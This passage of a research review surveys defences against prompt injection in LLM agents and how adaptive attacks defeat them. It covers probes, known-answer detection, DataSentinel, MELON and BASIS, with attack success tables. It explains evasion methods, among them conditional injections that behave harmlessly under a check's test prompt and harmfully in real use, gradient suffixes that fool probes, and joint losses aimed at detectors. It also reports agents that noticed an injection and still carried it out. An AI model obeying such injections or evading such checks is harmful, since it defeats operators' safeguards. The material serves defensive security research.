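| PISmith | 10 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average ASR | 32.1% | 12.5% | 2.92% | 14.2% | 5.00% | 3.75% |

He and colleagues claim that each attack succeeds against RETA less than 10% of the time. The highest success rate was 7.5%, which supports the claim but represents only three cases out of 40. If the 40 cases were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 20%.

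On Qwen3-4B, RETA is a large improvement over MetaSecAlign: attacks succeeded in 7 of 240 trials against RETA and 30 of 240 against MetaSecAlign. On Llama, they succeeded 9 times against RETA and 12 times against MetaSecAlign, and the whole advantage comes from Genetic Search. The other five attacks together succeeded 7 times against RETA and 4 times against MetaSecAlign.

The attacks also seem rather weak. They succeeded against the undefended models in only 32.1% and 14.2% of trials, even though a fixed attack had already beaten those models on the same cases. At least four of the six attacks used attacking models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and Genetic Search could make at most 200 attempts per case. Some attacks that failed against RETA might have succeeded with a better attacking model or a longer search.

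The tests also didn't concentrate on the weaknesses of a task-alignment judge. He and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, but the description they gave to Genetic Search covers only what the attacker can observe and omits the two checks on the assistant's reasoning. The search had access to the assistant's messages and might have worked out the rest, but nobody directed it to invent prerequisites.

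In AgentDojo's cases, the attacker also usually wants something unrelated to the user's request, which makes the test easier for RETA and the other three systems. A test full of cases like the $50 invoice would be harder for all four.

He and colleagues ran the attacks on their own defence and used only two small models. They left out systems that fix the assistant's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because they considered existing benchmarks unfair for that comparison. They also tested only single sessions, so an attacker could not plant something in the assistant's memory and use it later.

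RETA reduces utility only slightly compared with an undefended model. On Qwen3-4B, the assistant completed 60.8% of clean tasks, down from 61.9%, and 55.8% of tasks under adaptive attack, down from 57.5%. However, MetaSecAlign completed 69.2% under the same attacks, so RETA gains part of its extra security by completing fewer of the user's tasks. The reasoning also increases the time per task in the workspace setting from 4.4 to 11.3 seconds.

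He and colleagues looked at individual failures and found that in some successful attacks, the assistant wrote that the injected task was untrusted and then carried it out anyway. RETA's rewards depend on the whole run, so none of them measures whether each action agrees with the reasoning before it. He and colleagues suggest adding one that does.

In other cases, the assistant rejected information that it needed. A user who asks it to pay an invoice wants it to read the amount from the invoice, but RETA has learned to distrust retrieved text and sometimes abandons the task. An open request such as the to-do list is harder, because the user's words alone specify almost none of the necessary actions. Task Shield accepts items on the list as the user's tasks, including any that an attacker has added. An assistant that applied RETA's rule strictly would refuse the genuine items along with the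 attacker's.

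## Checks on a model's internal state and on repeated runs

Task Shield, PromptSleuth and RETA rely on a model to judge text that an attacker may have written or altered. Other defences measure how the text affects a model, either by examining the model's activations or by running the model again under a different instruction. Rewording an injection helps an attacker evade these checks only if it also changes that effect.

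### Task-drift probes

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, use "task drift" for any departure from the user's instructions that outside content causes. They think it too error-prone to define what an instruction is, or which instructions are malicious, so they look for a change in the model instead. Their method has three steps:

1. It gives the model the user's request in a template that asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. It records the activations at the last token, before the model writes anything.
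2. It repeats this with the retrieved document added after the request.
3. It subtracts the first set of activations from the second.

For a user request *u*, a document *d* and a layer *l* of the model, the difference vector is

Δₗ = *h*ₗ(*u*, *d*) − *h*ₗ(*u*)

where *h*ₗ is the list of numbers that the layer holds at the last token. A linear classifier, known as a probe, turns the difference into a probability:

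*p*(drift) = σ(*w* · Δₗ + *b*)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Because each request supplies its own starting point, the same probe can work for users with very different tasks.

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probes on passages from sources such as Wikipedia, into which they inserted other tasks, such as trivia questions. They left jailbreaks and malicious instructions out of the training data but tested the probes on them. The probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on six models. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a contaminated text higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

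The probes also seemed to respond to what the model treats as an instruction. They flagged questions phrased as direct instructions more than the same questions occurring naturally in a passage. The signal weakened when the prompt warned the model that the text contained instructions it should ignore.

### One suffix that evades every probe

*Bypassing Prompt Injection Detectors through Evasive Injections* (Rahman and Alouani, February 2026) used GCG, the gradient-based search mentioned earlier, to find a string of tokens that hides an injection from the probes. The attack targeted five probes at different depths of each model and combined their gradients, so the search favoured strings that fooled all five at once. The search began with one contaminated text and added another whenever the current string worked on most of the texts so far. It usually needed no more than 120 rounds.

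Rahman and Alouani then added a single suffix to the contaminated texts in a test set of about 31,000. All five probes classified the text as clean in 93.91% of cases on Phi-3 3.8B and 99.63% on Llama-3 8B. Without the suffix, all five Llama-3 probes had missed the same text in only 0.17% of cases. If the defender used a majority vote, texts with the suffix evaded detection more than 99.7% of the time on both models.

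These percentages measure how often the probes were wrong, not how often the model carried out the injected task. The search needs the weights of both the model and the probes. Abdelnabi and colleagues published their probes, but an outsider would not have the weights of probes that an operator trained itself and kept private.

Rahman and Alouani also trained new probes for Phi-3 on contaminated texts with suffixes attached, then tested them with ten suffixes not used in training. The table gives the results of a majority vote among the five probes.

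| Phi-3 3.8B | Original probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean texts passed | 94.32% | 85.25% |
| Contaminated texts flagged, no suffix | 99.74% | 99.47% |
| Contaminated texts flagged, new suffixes | 0.1% to 1.6% | 98.8% to 100% |

The retrained probes caught between 80% and 99% of the texts with new suffixes on the stricter measure, which required all five probes to be right. But the false-positive rate of the majority vote rose from under 6% to almost 15%. Part of the increase may come from the probe on the earliest layer, which flagged nearly every clean text after retraining. When that probe flags a clean text, only two more have to make the same mistake to form a majority, so a defender might do better without it.

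The ten suffixes were aimed at the original probes, so they were only a static test of the retrained ones. Rahman and Alouani also attacked the retrained probes directly, from several starting points, and report that finding a working suffix was very difficult. They give no success rate and do not say how long they searched, so the claim is hard to assess.

### Known-answer detection and DataSentinel

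Known-answer detection uses a model's weakness for injected instructions as an alarm. Before the assistant reads a document, a separate detector model receives an instruction to repeat a secret key, such as seven random letters, and to ignore the text that follows. The document comes next. If the detector's output contains the key, the document passes. If the key is missing, something in the document has probably diverted the detector. For a key *k*, a detection instruction *s*(*k*), a document *x* and a detector *g*, the rule is

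flag *x* if *k* does not appear in *g*(*s*(*k*), *x*)

The defender chooses a new key for each check, so an attacker cannot know it in advance and simply tell the detector to print it.

The method needs a detector that is easy to hijack. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried it with six ordinary models. The AUROC was about 0.98 with Gemma 2 2B and Mistral-Nemo but 0.5 with all three Qwen3 models, which kept repeating the key whether or not the document contained an injection.

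In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a detector to catch injections. Training alternates between altering injections so that the current detector misses them and adjusting the detector to catch the altered versions. Liu and colleagues report that the trained detector catches both existing and adaptive attacks.

The fine-tuned detector readily follows injected instructions, which an attacker can also exploit. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called DataFlip, which instructs the model to return the key if the surrounding prompt requests one, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. The attacker doesn't need to know the key, because the detector can read it in the same prompt as the injection.

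Let ε₁ be the chance that the detector obeys its own instruction despite the injection, and ε₂ the chance that it obeys the injection. An ordinary injection escapes only in the first case. DataFlip escapes in both, so its chance of passing is

ε₁ + ε₂

Fine-tuning lowers ε₁ by making the detector more likely to obey the injection, which raises ε₂. The sum therefore stays high.

Choudhary and colleagues first found that a conditional instruction made DataSentinel's detector output the key for 94.8% of 500 random keys. They then used DataFlip to inject seven standard language tasks. DataSentinel detected between 1.3% and 12.7% of attacks for six of the tasks, and 53.5% for the seventh, summarisation, which had been part of its training. The attack worked best with Claude 4 Sonnet as the assistant and sentiment analysis as the injected task. It passed the detector and produced the attacker's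 answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 93.8% without the detector.

They also compared DataSentinel with the Mistral 7B model from which it was made. The ranges below cover the seven tasks.

| | Mistral 7B | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs wrongly flagged | 79% to 100% | 0% to 1% |
| Standard combined attack missed | 0.8% to 8.5% | 0% |
| DataFlip missed | 4.5% to 11.7% | 46.5% to 98.7% |

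Choudhary and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not make DataSentinel more robust, since the original model missed far fewer DataFlip attacks. DataSentinel's miss rates are bad in their own right, but the comparison is unfair because the original model missed few attacks by flagging nearly everything, including most clean inputs.

In these tests of DataFlip, the attacker supplied the whole document, with no genuine content around the injection. In a real invoice, a conditional instruction about secret keys would look odd, and a detector of out-of-place text might catch it.

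Nasr and colleagues got past DataSentinel without an explicit condition. They used reinforcement learning to write text that made a model classify spam when its assigned task was to judge sentiment, or the reverse. One successful text made sentiment evidence for deciding whether a message was spam, rather than rejecting the assigned task. The attacks bypassed the detector every time, and the model was more than 80% accurate on the attacker's tasks, about the same as without a defence.

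### MELON and the masked second run

MELON looks for actions that the assistant would take regardless of what the user asked. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that an assistant's next action normally depends on the user's request, but depends mainly on the retrieved text once an injection has taken over. They therefore run the assistant twice at each step:

1. The original run has the user's request, the assistant's earlier actions and everything its tools have returned.
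2. The masked run has the same tool results, but a neutral prompt replaces the user's request. The prompt asks for something that normally needs no tools, such as a summary of the results.
3. MELON stores every tool call from the masked runs and compares each new call in the original run with all of them, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. If any pair scores above a threshold, it raises an alarm.

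Suppose a user asks for a summary of an invoice, and the invoice contains an instruction to email the user's contact list to a stranger. If the assistant sends that email both in a run with the user's request and in a run without it, the request cannot have been the reason.

MELON stores the masked run's tool calls because the two runs can make the same call at different times. In the original run, the assistant may finish the user's task before it starts the attacker's, while in the masked run it has no other task and starts the attacker's immediately. Zhu and colleagues considered raising an alarm whenever the masked run called a tool, but this would also have stopped runs in which the assistant had ignored the injection.

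On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON combined with a prompt defence had an attack success rate of 0.32% and a utility of 68.72%, against attacks that were not designed to defeat it. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on Llama 3.3 70B with a search program that revised its injections. The program succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence, because it happened to find injections that triggered the malicious call only in the original run. When they gave it the defence's paper and code, it soon began writing injections that told the model to do nothing harmful if it was only summarising a file, and the success rate rose to 95%. People in a red-teaming competition also found 69 successful injections.

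### Why conditional injections defeat both checks

Known-answer detection and MELON both assume that content which is harmless in the test will be harmless in use. The attacker needs a text *x* for which

behaviour(test prompt, *x*) = what the check expects of clean content

behaviour(real prompt, *x*) = what the attacker wants

The test prompt must differ from the real prompt, or the test would only repeat the real run. The model reads the injection together with whichever prompt it receives, so an attacker can write an injection that instructs the model to behave differently depending on the prompt. A better model may even make the attack easier, because it follows conditional instructions more reliably.

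Keeping the test prompt secret gives only limited protection. A search can find text that has different effects in the two runs without anyone describing the test, as MELON's 76% shows. Choudhary and colleagues also point out that an attacker can instead tie the condition to the user's real task. The earlier example, an instruction that applies only when the user asks to pay the invoice, would stay inactive under almost any test prompt. The attacker has to guess what the user will ask, but that is often easy with an invoice.

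Choudhary and colleagues suggest that defenders examine how the detector reaches its answer, for example by checking which parts of the input it attends to. This approach also relies on internal signals, so defenders would still need to establish what those signals measure.

### An injection's presence and its success

A model can notice an injection and ignore it, or follow one without any sign of having noticed. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested whether internal signals can tell these cases apart. They adapted five methods to the same prompts and ran them on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, with 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless inputs:

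- PIShield is a probe on the activations at the last token, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
- J-lens, a tool from Anthropic, shows which words the model is disposed to produce, and the test looked for words related to attacks.
- Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention has moved away from the trusted instruction.
- The role probe, adapted from Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion, measures how much the untrusted text resembles a system instruction inside the model.
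- The exposure probe, developed by Dong and colleagues, estimates whether an agent has just encountered an injection.

The table gives each method's AUROC separately for attacks that worked and attacks that failed.

| Method | Qwen, worked | Qwen, failed | Gemma, worked | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
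| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones, but failed attacks are the ones a defender least needs to catch. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and therefore to reject. The other three methods were better at detecting successful attacks, perhaps because they measure how the untrusted text influences the answer. But the successful attacks may also have differed from the failed ones in length, wording or type, and the adapted methods may not perform like the originals.

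Recognising an attack does not guarantee that an agent will resist it either. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns in which an agent encountered an injection and the exposure probe flagged it. In 47% of these turns, the agent explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

BASIS trains a separate probe for each question. It looks at the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. For each head, it adds up the attention that the last token pays to the developer's instruction (*S*ᵢₙₛ) and to the untrusted data (*S*data), and calculates

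ρ = *S*ᵢₙₛ / (*S*ᵢₙₛ + *S*data)

The ratio is near 1 when the head attends mostly to the instruction and near 0 when it attends mostly to the data. (The full formula adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.) One probe uses these ratios to estimate whether an injection is present, and the other uses them to estimate whether it will work. BASIS rejects the input only if both answers are yes.

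Across six models, the presence probe had an AUROC of 1.000. When Qin and colleagues used its score to predict which attacks would succeed, the AUROC was 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the probe trained to predict success. The success probe also used many more heads, typically 100 to 300 on Qwen3-8B, while the presence probe used about ten.

Separating the two questions reduces unnecessary refusals. In one test on Qwen3-8B with a simple instruction, 322 of 500 attacks failed without any defence. Attention Tracker rejected all 322, while BASIS rejected 40 of them (12.4%). But BASIS let through eight successful attacks (1.6% of the 500).

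Qin and colleagues also attacked BASIS with access to its probe scores. Their most effective attack used GCG to mislead the probe that predicts success. BASIS then caught 73.3% of successful attacks, down from 94.0%, and 24% of all attacks both worked and got through, up from 0.6%. That is still far below the 90% that would have succeeded without BASIS. However, the 24% is 12 cases out of 50, all on one model, one task and one instruction. No attacks got through when GCG targeted the presence probe, or when the researchers used AutoDAN, which is designed to keep its text readable.

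### Surface patterns

A probe can score well by learning something that merely accompanies attacks in its training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Cheng Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this in probes for harmful requests, a related problem. Their probes were at least 98% accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training, but accuracy often fell sharply on other collections. One probe on Gemma 3 27B went from 99.4% accuracy to detecting none of the harmful requests in another collection, HarmBench.

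They then replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these requests. When the researchers changed the sentence structure as well, the probes let most of the requests through. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections, which suggests the activations added little.

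Probes for injections may have the same problem. Gupta and Tembey cite Max Fomin's finding that activation probes could rely on recognising which dataset a prompt came from. They also cite Yanhang Li and colleagues, who showed that length, position or visual appearance could explain one injection probe's near-perfect score. Abdelnabi and colleagues guarded against some of these shortcuts by testing on longer passages and unfamiliar kinds of attack, but they built every contaminated example by inserting a separate task into a passage.

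Attention Tracker's results suggest that perfect scores can come from easy tests. Its AUROC was 1.000 on all six models in Qin and colleagues' experiments. In Gupta and Tembey's more varied collection, it was 0.794 on Qwen and 0.707 on Gemma for all attacks combined. The models and the exact method differed, so the test material may not account for the whole drop. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some of their attacks by checking whether the model followed them, but they never showed the attacker a detector's score. An adaptive attacker might therefore lower the figures further.

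### What rewording leaves unchanged

These checks can catch attacks that text checks miss. Pai's injections evaded detectors by presenting an order as an expert's opinion, but a probe or a second run can still raise an alarm if the disguised order redirects the model. Some internal signals can also help distinguish an attack that is likely to work from one that the model will ignore, which the text alone cannot show. Probes require access to the model's weights, while MELON and known-answer detection require extra model runs.

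These checks still assume that following an injection looks different from doing the user's task. On-topic injections can make the two look alike. MELON compares only tool calls, so it would miss an invoice that persuades the assistant to report a false total of $50, which requires no tool call. If a fraudster has replaced the supplier's bank details and the user asks to pay, the payment appears only in the original run, because the masked run lacks the user's request. MELON would therefore treat the transfer as part of the user's task. Known-answer detection would probably pass both invoices if they stated the false details without giving an instruction.

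Probes might do better, but an assistant has to attend closely to an invoice even to summarise it honestly, and a false total may produce much the same internal state as a true one. Probes also have trouble with open requests such as "do whatever this invoice asks". Abdelnabi and colleagues count following any instruction from a document as a malfunction, even if the instruction is harmless, so a probe working as intended could flag a legitimate payment.

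## How adaptive attacks are searched for and what they did to published defences

Researchers were breaking defences with adaptive attacks before prompt injection had a name. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who had also studied mimicry attacks, tested ten published methods for detecting adversarial images (pictures altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them) and got past all ten. A year later, they and Anish Athalye studied defences that obfuscate gradients, which means hiding the direction in which an attacker should change the image. Standard attacks fail against these defences, but the classifier still has its weaknesses, and a redesigned attack can find them. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen more defences, whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

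Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al.), which argues that researchers now test language-model defences less well than they tested image defences a decade ago. Most researchers either reuse a fixed list of old attacks or briefly run a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence.

Strong attacks are also harder to automate for text than for images. For images, a simple gradient program that needs little compute usually beats any human attacker. Text consists of separate tokens, and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. GCG, a gradient-based search, needs about 256,000 queries to optimise a string of 20 tokens, and people who experiment by hand often do better.

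### The search loop and its four forms

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps:

1. Propose one or more injections.
2. Score them by trying them on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the search, so that the next proposals build on what has worked so far.

Scoring is probably the hardest step to design. If the score records only success or failure, nearly all the early attempts score zero and the search is little better than guessing. Attackers therefore give credit for partial progress. In the evolutionary search that He and colleagues used, a language model scores each attempt from 0 to 10. An injection that makes the assistant start calling the tools the attacker needs can score 7 to 9 even if the attack fails.

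A poorly designed score can also mislead the search. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data, the goal was to make the model output a certain phrase. The attacking program learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score only because language models tend to echo repeated text, not because of anything specific to StruQ. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

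The loop takes four main forms. One is the gradient attack, which needs white-box access. GCG, for example, calculates which token replacements look most likely to produce the desired output, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks unreliable on language models and used one against only a single defence.

In the reinforcement-learning form, a language model writes the injections and training changes its weights. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacking model the methods section of the paper that described the defence. In each session, the model made five attempts at an injection and received the system's response and a score after each one. They ran 32 sessions for each case and trained the model to favour its more successful attempts. Against DataSentinel, the early attempts all failed, but midway through training the model found a few injections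 that partly worked and quickly refined them into a reliable attack.

Evolutionary search improves a pool of texts without changing the attacking model. Nasr and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro read a selection of earlier injections with their results and write eight new ones at a time. Their program grouped the injections by length and diversity and kept the best in each group, so that one successful trick did not displace the others. Tree search, a related method, branches out from promising attempts. *IterInject* (2026), which revises injections using feedback, criticises an earlier tree-search program, AgentVigil, for making generic changes without diagnosing in detail why an attempt failed.

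The fourth form is human red-teaming, in which people write injections, watch what happens and revise them.

### How a detector's score enters the objective

An attacker who faces a detector has to fool it and the assistant with the same text. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, combine the two aims in one formula. They place a string of tokens *S* next to the attacker's instruction and calculate two losses, where a lower loss is better for the attacker:

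*L*attack = −log *P*(the assistant begins the attacker's action)

*L*detect = −log *P*(the detector calls the text clean)

The program then searches for the string *S* that minimises

*L*joint = α *L*attack + (1 − α) *L*detect

The attacker chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the detector has no effect on the search, and lower values give it more weight.

As an invented example, suppose α is 0.5. One injection has an 80% chance of making the assistant act and a 1% chance of passing the detector, so its joint loss is about 2.41. Another has a 40% chance of making the assistant act and a 60% chance of passing the detector, so its joint loss is about 0.71. The search ranks the second injection higher because its loss is lower, even though it is half as likely to make the assistant act. Using the detector's probability also makes it possible to measure progress while the detector is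 still catching every attempt, which a pass or fail result would not allow.

Nasr and colleagues combined the two aims in a similar way against DataSentinel. They added the perplexity of the attacker's desired answer to 1.5 times the perplexity of the secret key in the detector's output, so a low total meant both outputs were likely. In their evolutionary attacks on injection classifiers, they showed the attacking model the classifier's verdict and confidence along with the assistant's response.

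### Eight defences for agents

Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an assistant reads a contaminated tool result. Half the cases involve a directly harmful action, such as a payment, and half involve stealing private data. They tested two assistants, one using Vicuna-7B and one using Llama 3 8B. The Llama assistant's format was compatible with only six of the defences.

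Every adaptive attack succeeded more than 50% of the time. The same instructions had succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and only 9% on Llama when they had no optimised string and faced no defence. ProtectAI's classifier flagged 61% of those original injections, but after the joint search it flagged 1% on Vicuna and 10% on Llama.

Two of the defences, perplexity filtering and paraphrasing, are meant specifically to stop optimised strings. The perplexity filter caught 65% of GCG's strings. Zhan and colleagues therefore switched to AutoDAN, which produces more readable text, and the filter caught only 1% of its strings. They used two strings against paraphrasing. The first makes the assistant follow the injection, and the second makes the paraphraser reproduce the first string along with the attacker's instruction.

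The table compares attack success rates for strings optimised against an undefended assistant with those for strings optimised against the defence as well.

| Defence and assistant | String ignores the defence | String adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter, Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing, Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

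These results show that an attacker can write an injection that survives paraphrasing, at least with access to the paraphraser's weights. Pai's tests had left that question open.

Zhan and colleagues assumed white-box access to everything, including the prompts, which few real attackers would have. Both models were small, and the strings directly influenced only the assistant's first action. In the data-theft cases on Vicuna, the adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 90% at the first step, where the assistant collects the data, compared with 48% for the original attacks against the same defences. At the second step, where it sends the data away, the rates were 75% and 64%. The study did not test combinations of defences or measure how often the defences disrupted harmless work.

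### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues' October 2025 study covers 12 defences, including some against jailbreaks. For each, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Four of the defences are not yet described in this report. RPO automatically optimises a piece of text to prevent jailbreaks and adds it to the prompt, while Circuit Breakers trains the model to resist them. PIGuard is a prompt injection classifier, and Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google.

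In the table, the fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard message. A dash marks defences that the researchers tested on other benchmarks. The AgentDojo results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. Where a defence has several adaptive results, the table gives the highest from an automated attack.

| Defence | Kind | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
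| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% |
| Sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| DataSentinel | Secret test | – | Over 80% |
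| MELON | Secret test | 0% | 89% |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper, for example, reported 2% on AgentDojo. The DataSentinel figure is the assistant's accuracy on the attacker's task, since the attacks got past the detector every time. The attacks on MELON and DataSentinel made the system behave differently in the test than in real use.

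The search succeeded in 100% of cases when Gemini had no defence. Compared with that baseline, spotlighting made almost no difference and PIGuard reduced success by 29 percentage points. PIGuard also reduced Gemini's utility from 74% to 39%, so some of that protection interfered with legitimate work.

GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The table gives its results and the median number of attempts the search needed on each model, counting only the cases where the search succeeded.

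| Defence | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive ASR | GPT-5 Mini, utility | GPT-5 Mini, attempts | Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 72% | 58 | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 47% | 76% | 73.5 | 14 |
| Sandwiching | 69% | 75% | 38 | 14 |
| ProtectAI | 81% | 42% | 81 | 30 |
| PIGuard | 49% | 54% | 82 | 46 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 75% | 77% | 45 | 21 |
| Model Armor | 56% | 61% | 76 | 22 |
| MELON | 71% | 66% | 110 | 20 |

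The standard AgentDojo message never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search succeeded against the model in three-quarters of cases. A test using only the standard message would therefore have missed the model's vulnerability.

Spotlighting gave the most encouraging result here, lowering the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without reducing utility. However, the search ran only once for each case, and its results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues believe that repeated runs would achieve a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this. Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini or Llama 3.3 70B.

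Nasr and colleagues say that all four filters substantially reduce utility, but in their own figures, PromptGuard 2 barely changes utility on Gemini and slightly increases it on GPT-5 Mini. It also gave almost no protection, so none of the four filters was effective without reducing utility.

The researchers used 80 AgentDojo cases and left out the bank setting, which they considered less realistic, so the study provides the least evidence about attacks on payments.

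### What the successful injections looked like

Many of the successful injections looked harmless and gave no sign of overriding the user's request. One that got past ProtectAI's classifier presented deleting a file as a company rule for rescheduling meetings. A classifier that flagged such text would also flag many genuine company rules.

Nasr and colleagues published successful injections for a calendar task in which the user wants a list of participants and the attacker wants an email sent to an outside address. Most connect the email to the list, for example with the claim that the assistant must send the email to get the complete list or to record that someone has requested the list. These are the false prerequisites described for task-alignment judges, and the search program found them without specific guidance.

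The program's tendency to connect the injected task with the user's is a problem for consistency checks. It made this connection even when the assistant had no defence, which suggests that the connection also helps to persuade the assistant. However, none of the 12 defences is a task-alignment judge. Sending the email does not really help to list the participants, so a judge that recognised the claim as false could still reject the injected task. The study does not show how often Task Shield or RETA would do so.

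The same trick defeated sandwiching, which reminds the assistant of the user's task. When an attack makes the attacker's action seem necessary for that task, the reminder gives the assistant even more reason to carry out the action. Most of the successful attacks on StruQ and the other trained models instead imitated system instructions.

Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies among the successful attacks. The search tried encodings, other languages, fake system logs and other known methods, then refined those that worked.

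### People and programs on the same cases

Nasr and colleagues ran an online human red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants saw the user's task and the attacker's goal, submitted injections, and watched the assistant's reasoning and tool calls. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. A successful injection earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, so participants had a reason to keep refining injections that already worked. They produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

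The search program and the participants had 29 scenarios in common. The program succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 attempts at each, while the participants collectively succeeded in all 29.

That comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as a human success if any of up to several hundred people succeeded, while the program had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two. People may still be more efficient, since the best participant needed as few as 50 attempts.

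The share of individual submissions that worked was much lower. With MELON defending Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without a defence. Spotlighting seemed to have the opposite effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the model so much weaker. The defended and undefended versions were separate challenges, so different people may have attempted them, or the same people may have reused successful injections from one in the other. Beginners and people who submitted the same text repeatedly also affected the rates.

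### The re-test on two small models

He et al. re-tested seven older defences before building RETA. The highest attack success rate against each defence, averaged across defences, nearly doubled on Qwen3-4B when the attacks were adaptive, although the adaptive tests used only cases selected as vulnerable. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose from about 12.4% to 23.9%.

| Qwen3-4B with | Best static attack | Best adaptive attack |
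|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |

In the first row, the success rate rose by 11.3 percentage points even though there was no defence to adapt to, so stronger attacks in general or more vulnerable cases must explain some of the increase in the other rows. But they can hardly explain PIGuard's increase of 44 points. PIGuard reduced the average success rate of all the static attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%, but the average for the six adaptive attacks was slightly higher with PIGuard (33.8%) than without it (32.1%).

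The defences that looked best against static attacks had some of the largest increases in attack success under adaptive attack, while the success rate against sandwiching hardly changed. On Llama, the best static and adaptive attacks on sandwiching each succeeded 10% of the time. A developer who relied on the static results for Qwen would have chosen PIGuard over sandwiching, even though sandwiching did much better under adaptive attack.

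Evolutionary search was the most successful adaptive attack in every row. It could make 200 attempts per case, compared with 80 for two of the reinforcement-learning attacks. A third could make 260 and still did worse than evolutionary search, but its attacking model had only 1.5 billion parameters. The results therefore do not show that evolutionary search is better than reinforcement learning in general.

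Most of the defences did much better here than in Nasr and colleagues' study. With sandwiching, for example, the best attack had a success rate of 27.5%, compared with 95% or more on three of the four models in theirs. One likely reason is that Nasr and colleagues used a much more capable model to write the injections and allowed up to 800 attempts. The two studies also used different assistants, cases and versions of MetaSecAlign.

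### Objections to the high success rates

Nasr and colleagues argue that a system is not secure if a few days of computing can break it, even if hardly any real attacker has an unlimited budget. Their successful searches were also short, with a median of between 13 and 110 attempts, depending on the model and defence. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts.

Attackers may find it harder to get the feedback these searches use than to make enough attempts. The search program used by He and colleagues could read everything the assistant wrote and every tool call it made. Nasr and colleagues' program also received the classifier's confidence. Someone who sends a fraudulent invoice to a company would normally see none of this and might learn only whether the money arrived. If the company uses a public model and a detector that anyone can download, an attacker can practise on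 a copy. However, none of the three studies measured how well injections developed this way transfer to a system with a different prompt or tools.

The attack success rates also don't give a reliable ranking of the 12 defences, so PIGuard's 71% does not make it the best of them. Nasr and colleagues say the figures may not be comparable, because they used different attacks and followed each original paper's choice of benchmark. They wanted to show that the earlier tests were too weak, and one successful adaptive attack is enough to show that. If an attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attacker may not have tried hard enough.

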